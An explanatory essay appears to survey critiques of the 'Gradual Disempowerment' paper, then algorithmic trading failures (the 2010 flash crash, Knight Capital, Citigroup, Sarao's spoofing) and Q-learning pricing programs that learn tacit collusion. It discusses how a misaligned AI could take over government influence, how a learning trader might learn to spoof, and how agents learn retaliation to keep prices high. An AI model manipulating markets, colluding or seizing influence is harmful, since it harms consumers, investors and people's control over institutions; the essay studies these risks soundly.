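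*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism of the paper, is an online post that suggests a way around the first of these problems. The government could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, which they would have to invest and could spend only the returns from. People would then have an income without a new political decision every year. Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. A colleague, answering for Kulveit, added that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The proposal would make people safer, but they would still need a government that respected their property.

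"Gradual Disempowerment" also predicts that the same pressures will act on every system at once. AI companies already have reasons to oppose regulation, and governments have reasons to race each other, so the state may be weakening just when people need it to fix the economy. But the links between the systems could also spread improvements. The post's author asked why systems that start out in fairly good shape would not keep each other that way. The paper shows that harm can spread between systems, but does not measure whether it would spread faster than correction.

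### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper describes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even in a wealthy economy.

When people's share of the economy shrinks, they can also become worse off in absolute terms, because some goods are in fixed supply. Suppose people's incomes triple while the economy and the price of land both grow thirtyfold. Each person can buy three times as much of anything whose price has stayed the same, but only a tenth as much land. Food needs land, so it could become expensive while entertainment and advice cost almost nothing. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

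This step is not inevitable, because a government could reserve land for people or tax its other uses. But relative disempowerment would make such measures harder to pass. Relative disempowerment is also harder to notice, since growth and rising incomes would look like success. The paper compares it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways have more means than ever to make and share their art but have little influence over the countries they live in.

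### No hidden goal required

Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI system with a goal of its own. A company automates to save money, and a ministry automates to clear a backlog. Each AI system can do exactly what its institution asks, so the goals are the institution's, and people can become powerless without anyone intending it.

The argument also matters if an AI system does have a goal of its own. One commenter on the post noted that even serious misalignment might not be catastrophic as long as the economy needed people. Another replied that terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large part of their population, because they needed the people. An AI system that had gained influence over such a government would also need them, so it would have to keep them fed and reasonably cooperative. If tax revenue, police and administration no longer depended on people, that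 constraint would disappear. The system would also have less to do, because people would already have handed over the authority it wanted.

### Could people live on what they own?

If human work becomes worthless, all income will go to the owners of capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that these owners are people, who could have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could keep making copies until wages only just covered the cost of the computers, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax the systems' earnings. Because only a small fraction of people own much capital, the post predicts that a few people will become extremely powerful, but it questions why everyone would lose power.

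In reply, Kulveit and colleagues can point to the English landed aristocracy, an example they take from the researcher Beren Millidge. The aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In the comments, Kulveit added that it is hard to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. A colleague pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another commenter answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. This seems right, so the restrictions would concentrate wealth among well-connected people rather than transfer it to AI.

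Kulveit also argued that owners might keep their legal title but lose control, as the British monarch did with tax revenue. Medieval kings could spend the taxes collected for them. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has almost no say in how the money is spent. A commenter objected that this change did not happen quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example shows that control can separate from ownership, but it gives little reason to expect owners to give up control without resisting.

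The capital argument is fairly strong for people who already own a lot, but for everyone else it depends on government redistribution.

### Would leaders and voters notice in time?

The post's main objection is that if engineers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers would warn the few dozen people who, in its view, control the leading governments and AI companies, and that these people are few enough to reach a deal. Carl Shulman made a similar argument in the debate over the production web. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

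Kulveit rejected the idea that a few dozen people control a state or a large company. The person at the top often serves the organization more than it serves them, and Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution. If it obeyed the president personally, the republic would turn into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. The post's author asked why officeholders would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. Kulveit did not answer in the thread.

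Other replies dealt with leaders who do get a warning. One co-author suggested that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders had done so, the rest would feel pressure to follow. Countries that want to cooperate may also fail to agree on how to divide the benefits. Another commenter noted that political leaders already choose bad advisers when better ones are available.

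The post also attempts the strongest case for the other side. In this scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell less AI that tells uncomfortable truths. Governments want AI that justifies their race with other governments. Eventually nobody with influence hears the warning, even though engineers know how to build a truthful system. The post describes this case as more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because companies need honest answers for their own work.

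Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the argument holds for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well, but not for AI that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The post's author replied that even with the more modest kind of alignment, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

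Ordinary voters would also have time to react, because the process is gradual. The post argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have capable AI to help, and that much of the work can therefore wait. This is more convincing for absolute disempowerment, which nobody could miss, than for relative disempowerment. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that waiting makes it harder to take decisions back, because governments that concentrate on visible crises lose the experts they would need to do so. In Sahoo's simulation, safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but do not prevent it. Those numbers depend on the rates of decline Sahoo assumed, so they illustrate the argument but do not test it.

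### Would people fight back?

Other critics think the paper portrays people as too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. When machines threatened their living, English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers used a strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

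Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of AI companies. The paper describes a loss that is global and permanent, so a few large countries that kept people in charge would prove it wrong, at least if they could stay competitive.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which society reacts strongly enough to the expected arrival of very advanced AI to redirect its development. The term plays on "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms everything. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be false because it alarmed enough people to prevent it.

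Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to make it much harder. Timing therefore matters a great deal, because workers can win concessions while employers still need them, and protesters have a better chance while the police are human. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines, even though the state still needed human soldiers to put them down. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then it might be too late to succeed.

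### How fast can organizations change?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organizations than by what AI can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Regulation, professional standards and inertia slow change in other fields. Kapoor et al. see existing institutions as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform.

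If they are right, people have longer to respond than the paper might suggest. Many of the obstacles are people whose agreement an institution still needs, such as doctors who must approve a treatment, so a slow transition preserves some implicit alignment while it lasts. But a slow transition still leads to the same outcome. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the obstacles, for instance by speeding up drug testing, which could save many lives. Some such reforms would also reduce the number of people whose agreement matters.

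### What the labor data show

If institutions are starting to need people less, employment figures might show it. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the totals at roughly 31.9 million actual jobs against 33.4 million on the trend, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The report found that the shortfall comes from weaker hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

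RAISE US has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes it as a nonprofit that has more than $500 million for retraining and similar programs and whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

*Rough time for office workers* (Burning Glass Institute, 2026) contains the finding most relevant to the paper's premise. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together make up over 40% of US GDP, have kept growing while their employment has fallen since late 2022.

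The economy as a whole has gained 3.7 million jobs since April 2023. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000, but other employers added 4.4 million jobs. AI may be only part of the reason for the white-collar decline. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. The decline in the core office sectors began around the time ChatGPT came out, before many firms could have reorganized their work around it.

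AI might reduce pay before it reduces employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations, drawing on records of how people use the AI model Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, and top earners showed no significant change. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation.

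Standard employment statistics struggle to capture the new kinds of work that technology creates, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* points out. They also count how many people institutions employ, not how many they need. A bank might keep a thousand loan officers who approve whatever its software recommends. The officers would still be counted as employed, but they could no longer influence the bank by threatening to leave. The statistics also don't show whether a government still depends on its citizens for taxes or soldiers.

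Rising employment and wages would not settle the question either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Labor's share of GDP is a better guide than the number of office jobs, because it measures how much of the economy's income people still earn by working. Edlich and Slok estimate the wages lost to AI at $28 billion a year or more, which is about 0.1% of a GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Labor's share is around 60%.

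## Trading algorithms: the 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Stock and futures exchanges handed routine decisions to software earlier than most offices. They also keep detailed records, so investigators can often reconstruct what happened when the software went wrong. In the best-known case, the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained either movement. The broker Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 each sent the market billions of dollars' worth of orders by mistake.

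### The order that started the flash crash

The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000, and all E-minis traded on a single electronic exchange, which CME Group runs. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the market was already under stress that day because of the European debt crisis.

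At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this description from a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulators for shares and futures. A human trader would probably have slowed down as the price fell, but the program had no instruction to do so.

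Buyers were already becoming scarce. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official about the investigation, reports that traders had standing orders to buy about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day. By 2:40 p.m. only 15,000 were left, and about five minutes later, roughly 1,000. Few traders could have noticed, because the orders closest to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow. The missing orders were further from the current price, and such orders matter only when the price moves a lot.

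High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first E-mini contracts. Other traders also bought many of them and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon resold their contracts, often to each other. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling more.

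The E-mini's steepest fall began at about 2:41 p.m. and took roughly 5% off its price in four minutes. In the last half-second of the fall, the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, on the sale of about 1,100 contracts. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 p.m. it was almost back to its earlier level.

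For many individual shares, the most extreme prices came after the pause. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Prices like one cent came from placeholder orders that dealers had entered without expecting anyone to trade on them. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities (286 in the SEC's early count) took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges cancelled them. Trades at half the normal price did not meet the 60% threshold, so people who had sold at that price bore the loss.

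### How far the rule fed on its own volume

Suppose that 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume then sells 9,000. If fast traders resell each of those contracts twice, the original sale and the resales add 27,000 to the volume. If other trading stays at 100,000, the total is 127,000, and the program next sells 11,430. It now sells 27% more per minute in response to trading that it caused.

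Under these assumptions, the effect would soon level off. With two resales per contract, the third order would be about 12,090 contracts and later ones would approach 12,330, so the program would end up selling 37% faster than it started. More generally, if fast traders resell each contract *r* times, volume settles at 100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + *r*)), and it grows without limit only if they resell each contract more than about ten times. A 37% acceleration is serious, but it would not empty a market by itself. The crash also needed buyers to withdraw and others to sell as prices fell.

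Another difficulty is that the program sold fastest while the price was recovering. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m., or 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 by 2:51, or about 6,700 a minute. If its sales had pushed the price down directly, the price should have fallen fastest in those last six minutes. Berman answers that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. That fits the recovery, since a market with plenty of buyers can absorb sales that would overwhelm one with hardly any.

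### What the other traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts on May 6 and the three days before. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. These accounts did about 34% of the trading on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were far too small to absorb an order for 75,000. Slower dealers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, investors who were building up or running down large positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought.

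The paper's main finding is that the high-frequency traders' purchases and sales had the same statistical relationship to price changes during the crash as on the days before. Shortly before the pause, these traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further as they sold. The analysis can't show whether the selling caused the fall or the fall caused the selling, but there is no sign in it that the traders' programs malfunctioned or changed strategy. The programs caused no trouble on ordinary days, but this time the market received an unusually large order, and the traders using them didn't have enough money to absorb it.

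In the stock market, many firms stopped trading altogether. According to Berman's summary of weeks of SEC staff interviews with dealers and fund managers, prices were moving so fast that firms had hit their own limits on losses and holdings, or suspected that their data was wrong. These safeguards protected each firm but together removed the buyers that everyone else was relying on. At one point nobody would spend $25 million on Procter & Gamble shares at 23% below their earlier price, though the shares rose by more than 25% within minutes of reaching their low.

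The flash crash is a clear example of an outcome that no one sought. The fund wanted to sell, the fast traders wanted to avoid large holdings, and the dealers wanted to limit their losses. Accenture's share price could fall to a cent without any program violating its owner's instructions.

### The Sarao prosecution

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the crash. They accused him of "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders just above the best price on offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that they almost never traded. On May 6 it ran for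 more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders.

Sarao admitted the CFTC's allegations, pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and had to pay more than $38 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He avoided prison because he had helped the government identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

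Sarao's admission establishes that he manipulated prices that day, but it is weaker evidence that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused it. They studied orders as well as completed trades, millisecond by millisecond, and found that a surplus of sell orders some distance from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. Sarao's orders were also worth about a twentieth of the fund's. His program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest fall, but they might already have scared buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, because other firms' programs may have been monitoring for such a surplus.

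Aldrich and colleagues, who name the fund company as Waddell & Reed, mostly agree with the regulators that its order and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash. They are less sure what caused the recovery. CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause, which let traders enter new orders. But the public record of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had fallen up to 90 seconds behind, and prices also began to recover just after the system started labelling these late reports as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. However, most of the dealers in Berman's interviews took prices directly from the exchanges and said the delays had not affected their trading in individual shares. Aldrich and colleagues call their own finding tentative.

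Sarao's case differs from the rest of that day's events because he had a goal and used software to change what other people and programs did. The false information in the software's orders was enough to do this, so it never needed to complete a trade.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight rewrote part of this system so that customers could join a new program for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure that followed to decisions Knight had made years earlier.

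The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. A technician installing the new code in late July 2012 missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

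On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., orders for the new program switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. The server kept sending out pieces of each order because it could no longer detect when the order was complete. Another part of Knight's software registered that the orders were complete but did not pass this on.

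The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. The account holding them had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

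Nobody wanted these trades, so Knight is also a case in which no one held the goal, although the parts that interacted badly were all inside one firm. That made the fault easier to find than the cause of the flash crash. An engineer could trace Knight's failure to one server, whereas in 2010 each program may have worked as its owner intended.

The harm also spread to investors with no connection to Knight. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors paid too much that morning and others got a bargain.

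### Citigroup's mistaken basket, May 2, 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London trading arm made the first mistake and then approved it twice. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a single basket, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains why the trader missed the error. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 instead of the real price of about $7,684. It multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

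The order-entry system then produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large banks, attributes 65 of them to "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override. Most of the other 646, which were "soft", warned that an order for a particular share was worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30% of that share's normal daily trading volume. The whole basket also had a soft limit of $100 million, but without the data feed this warning could not show the basket's value.

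The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down. A second window then showed the value of what was left, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The human check failed even though the software had clearly displayed the problem.

| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
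| After the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Still free to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped most of the order. The algorithm was set to spread the remaining sales over the whole day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had accepted. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

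Several people could have caught the mistake. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave. The team covering for it was phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had dropped, and did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. A third team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed 20 minutes after the order had ended and followed up four hours later. The trader was the first to notice, at 9:07 a.m., after seeing a large and growing position on another screen, and cancelled the order three minutes later.

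The trader both caused the incident and ended it, which is a problem for anyone relying on human approval as a safeguard. Approval failed when the trader had to judge a long list of warnings in a hurry, but the trader later noticed the mistake because a single number was obviously wrong.

### What trading halts and price bands catch

The flash crash led exchanges to extend the kind of pause that had worked in the E-mini. That pause was designed to stop chain reactions of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. If a chain reaction would push the E-mini more than six points beyond its last price, the exchange paused trading and reopened with an auction. *Velocity Logic* describes a similar pause that CME Group uses when futures prices move too far too fast.

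The SEC approved a trial in which stock exchanges paused trading in a share whose price had moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Exchanges later adopted price bands, which prevent trades outside a range around the recent price. The bands make trades at one cent almost impossible, reduce the need to cancel trades afterwards, and let a price recover without stopping the market.

A halt works whatever caused the price to move, so the exchange doesn't need to understand what the programs are doing. It also stops everyone at once. In 2010 dealers had stopped at different times, which left some trading in an almost empty market. Five seconds is long enough for programs to submit new orders and for prices to reflect more than the last few panic sales, though it is too short for people to confer.

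Berman pointed out that price bands treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause. A fault that affects many shares may not move any one of them enough to trigger a halt. Knight made up more than a fifth of the volume in 75 stocks whose prices moved by over 5%. Only 37 of them moved by more than 10%, so a 10% trigger could have stopped trading in about half at most, and the faulty server would have kept trading the others. At Citigroup, an internal control suspended an order once the share's price had moved by 15%. It stopped only eight of the 284 orders in the basket, although a whole index fell by 4%.

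### Limits before an order leaves the firm

A broker's own systems can stop a mistaken order before it reaches the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their size, price or repetition. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

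The rule already applied to Knight when its server failed. Knight checked orders as they entered its systems, but not adequately at the last point before they went to the exchanges, where Power Peg multiplied them. A simple comparison of the orders entering and leaving that system would have exposed the fault. The certificate that Knight's chief executive had signed a few months earlier stated only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

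Citigroup had also had warnings, as the Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticized its trading controls since 2018. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by the time of the incident that limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such limit, though one would have stopped the entire order. Staff had raised the threshold for suspending orders from a 5% price move to 15% when COVID-19 unsettled markets in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. Citigroup added the missing limit within two weeks of the incident, and the two regulators later fined it almost £62 million in total.

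Both firms tended to fix the most recent problem without addressing the wider weakness. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that one system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Good limits of this kind would probably have prevented the Knight and Citigroup incidents, but it is much less clear that they would have stopped the flash crash. The fund meant to sell 75,000 contracts, and its program sold them in pieces. A broker would have had to consider how the order would affect other traders, not just whether the customer could afford it. Such limits would be even less likely to work if many firms relied on the same AI model. If fifty funds each sold 1,500 contracts on its advice, they would put as many on the market as the fund did in 2010, and no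 order would look unusual to the broker handling it.

### What a shared record can explain

Investigators needed a few weeks to collect the E-mini data, because all the trading took place on one exchange. The stock market data took three months. Each exchange stored its records in its own format, and it was hard even to match a trade with the price on offer at the time. The SEC had proposed a consolidated audit trail in May 2010 and later adopted one, a single record that follows each order from the customer to the exchange, including any changes and cancellations.

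Such a record is most useful against someone like Sarao, who left a pattern of placing, moving and withdrawing orders. It can also connect trades that look harmless on any one exchange. But regulators usually read it after the damage is done, so its effect on the next incident depends on whether they find the cause and change something. Berman also hoped that building the record would force firms to tidy up their systems. He based this on his experience of installing risk controls at banks and funds, which is weak evidence of how exchanges would respond.

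The record of orders also doesn't show why a program acted. The SEC learned why dealers had withdrawn in 2010 only by interviewing them, with 20 or more staff holding up to four long interviews a day. Aldrich and colleagues said that lack of access to firms' algorithms was one of the main obstacles to explaining the crash. If an AI agent had decided to withdraw, there might be no one to interview who knew the reason. Investigators would need the agent's instructions, the data it had received and the version of the model that was running, none of which is in the record of orders.

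### Could a trading system learn to manipulate a market?

The fund's program, Power Peg and Citigroup's algorithm all followed fixed rules. None could search for another way to reach an objective when the first failed, so these incidents are not evidence that an AI system would pursue a goal of its own through a market. They show that such a system would need little authority to have a large effect. Power Peg had permission only to send orders, and Sarao's program moved prices with orders that almost never traded.

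Unlike all of these, a system that learns from its profits could develop trading methods that nobody at its firm suggested. Suppose the firm rewards it for trading gains and lets it try many patterns of orders. If placing and withdrawing large orders moves prices in a profitable direction, the system may come to do it regularly. It would still be pursuing the firm's goal of profit. Learning systems might also learn that they earn more by not competing with each other, a possibility that researchers have studied closely in the pricing of ordinary goods.

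The law against spoofing would be hard to apply to a learning system that spoofed, because the offense depends on intent. Sarao was accused of placing orders he meant to cancel. Honest dealers also cancel many orders, because they have to update their prices whenever the market moves. With a learning system, the firm's managers might not have intended to mislead anyone, and the software might contain no instruction to do so. A regulator could still show from the audit trail that the orders misled other traders and that the firm profited. But to punish the firm under a rule about intent, it would have to show that someone there knew what the system was doing, which gives managers a reason not to look closely.

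## Pricing systems that learn to keep prices high

The law on price-fixing has a gap much like the one in the law on spoofing. It mostly applies to sellers who agree on their prices, but sellers can sometimes keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. People find this hard to do, especially when there are more than two or three sellers, but experiments suggest that pricing software can learn it.

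### Two sellers and a phone cable

Suppose two online sellers stock the same phone cable, which costs each of them $1. A hundred people buy one every day. They all choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Prices move in steps of ten cents.

If both sellers charge $2, each sells 50 cables and earns $50 a day. A seller who cuts the price to $1.90 gets all the customers and earns $90. The other seller has the same reason to cut, so the price keeps falling until both charge $1.20 and earn $10. It stops there, because one more cut would double a seller's sales but halve the profit on each cable.

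Now suppose each seller expects the other to respond to any price cut by charging $1.20 for five days. Undercutting earns $90 on the first day and $10 on each of the next five, or $140 in total. Staying at $2 earns $300 over the same six days. So both sellers stay at $2 without having to contact each other, and customers together pay $80 a day more than they would under competition.

This is collusion because each seller expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. High prices alone could mean only that the sellers haven't learned they could earn more by cutting them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) raises this doubt about a 2008 experiment. The programs in it kept prices high even when they had no memory of past prices, so they could not have been punishing each other for price cuts.

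### How a program learns to retaliate

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from trial and error. The program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, here the prices that both sellers charged last time, and each column for a price the program could charge next. Each entry estimates the total profit from choosing that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After every choice, the program updates one entry:

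new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate, and δ determines how much the future counts. In the main example, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

With these values, earning $50 a day forever is worth $1,000 (50 ÷ 0.05). Suppose one cable seller's program estimates that undercutting is worth $1,100, because it often worked early on. The program tries it again, earns $90 and ends up in a price war, where its highest estimate for any price is $820. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 1,100 + 0.15 × (90 + 0.95 × 820), or about $1,065. After four such attempts the estimate falls below $1,000, and staying at $2 becomes the higher-valued choice.

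A program can learn to retaliate in the same way. If a rival undercuts its $2 price, it sells nothing, so it learns that it earns more by cutting its own price. Later it learns that it earns more by raising its price again than by staying in a price war. It has to experiment to learn this, so it starts by choosing prices at random and does so less and less often.

### What Calvano and colleagues found

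Other researchers had already seen learning programs set high prices, but Calvano and colleagues were the first to show clearly that the programs had learned strategies that keep prices high. In their simulated market, two firms sold similar but not identical products, so a firm that charged more lost only some of its customers. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. Its memory held only the last pair of prices, so its table had 225 rows, one for each possible pair, and 3,375 entries in total. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

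They measured collusion by how far profit rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. If competing firms would each earn $100 and colluding firms $200, a profit of $185 counts as 85%. The programs reached 70% to 90%, depending on the settings, and 85% in the main example. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

The researchers then took control of one program and made it undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price too, for example by about 13% from a price of 1.78. In most cases, both prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts reduced the undercutting firm's long-run profit, typically by 3% to 4%.

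Two further tests make it unlikely that the high prices were a mistake. When the programs had no memory, and so could not retaliate, most of the extra profit disappeared. Most of it also disappeared when the programs gave little weight to future profits, so that retaliation hardly affected their choices.

Collusion was weakest when another firm kept entering and leaving the market at random. The profit gain then fell below 60%, and undercutting was often profitable. The researchers mostly tested such complications one at a time, but real markets have several at once. All their programs were also of the same type, which may have made coordination easier.

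### Would a firm wait that long?

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Few shops would let software set partly random prices for that long.

Calvano and colleagues point out that profits began to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested how well such training would carry over by pairing programs that had each learned against a different rival. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. The gain then recovered, though not completely, in less than a tenth of the original training time. A tenth of that time would still be almost ten months if prices changed every five minutes.

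Competitors could also take advantage of a program while it learns. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists this risk and the long training time as practical barriers to collusion by Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues found that a clever opponent could exploit very little once the programs had finished learning, but they left open how much it could exploit before then. So the experiment gives good evidence that programs built only to seek profit can end up colluding, but much weaker evidence that firms would keep them running long enough for that to happen.

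Speed is less of an obstacle in finance, where 850,000 periods take about ten days at one price change a second. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated Q-learning traders who had private information about what an asset was worth. Traders who compete on such information trade heavily on it, which moves the price and uses up the profit. The programs learned to trade more cautiously and earned more. When there was little random trading by others, they could detect a trader who traded more heavily, and they learned to punish it. When there was a lot, punishment was impossible, but the programs still traded cautiously because they shared a flaw in how they learned, which was that each stopped trading heavily after a few unlucky losses and rarely tried it again. Only the caution enforced by punishment is collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition, although profits were high in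 both cases.

### Gas stations in Germany

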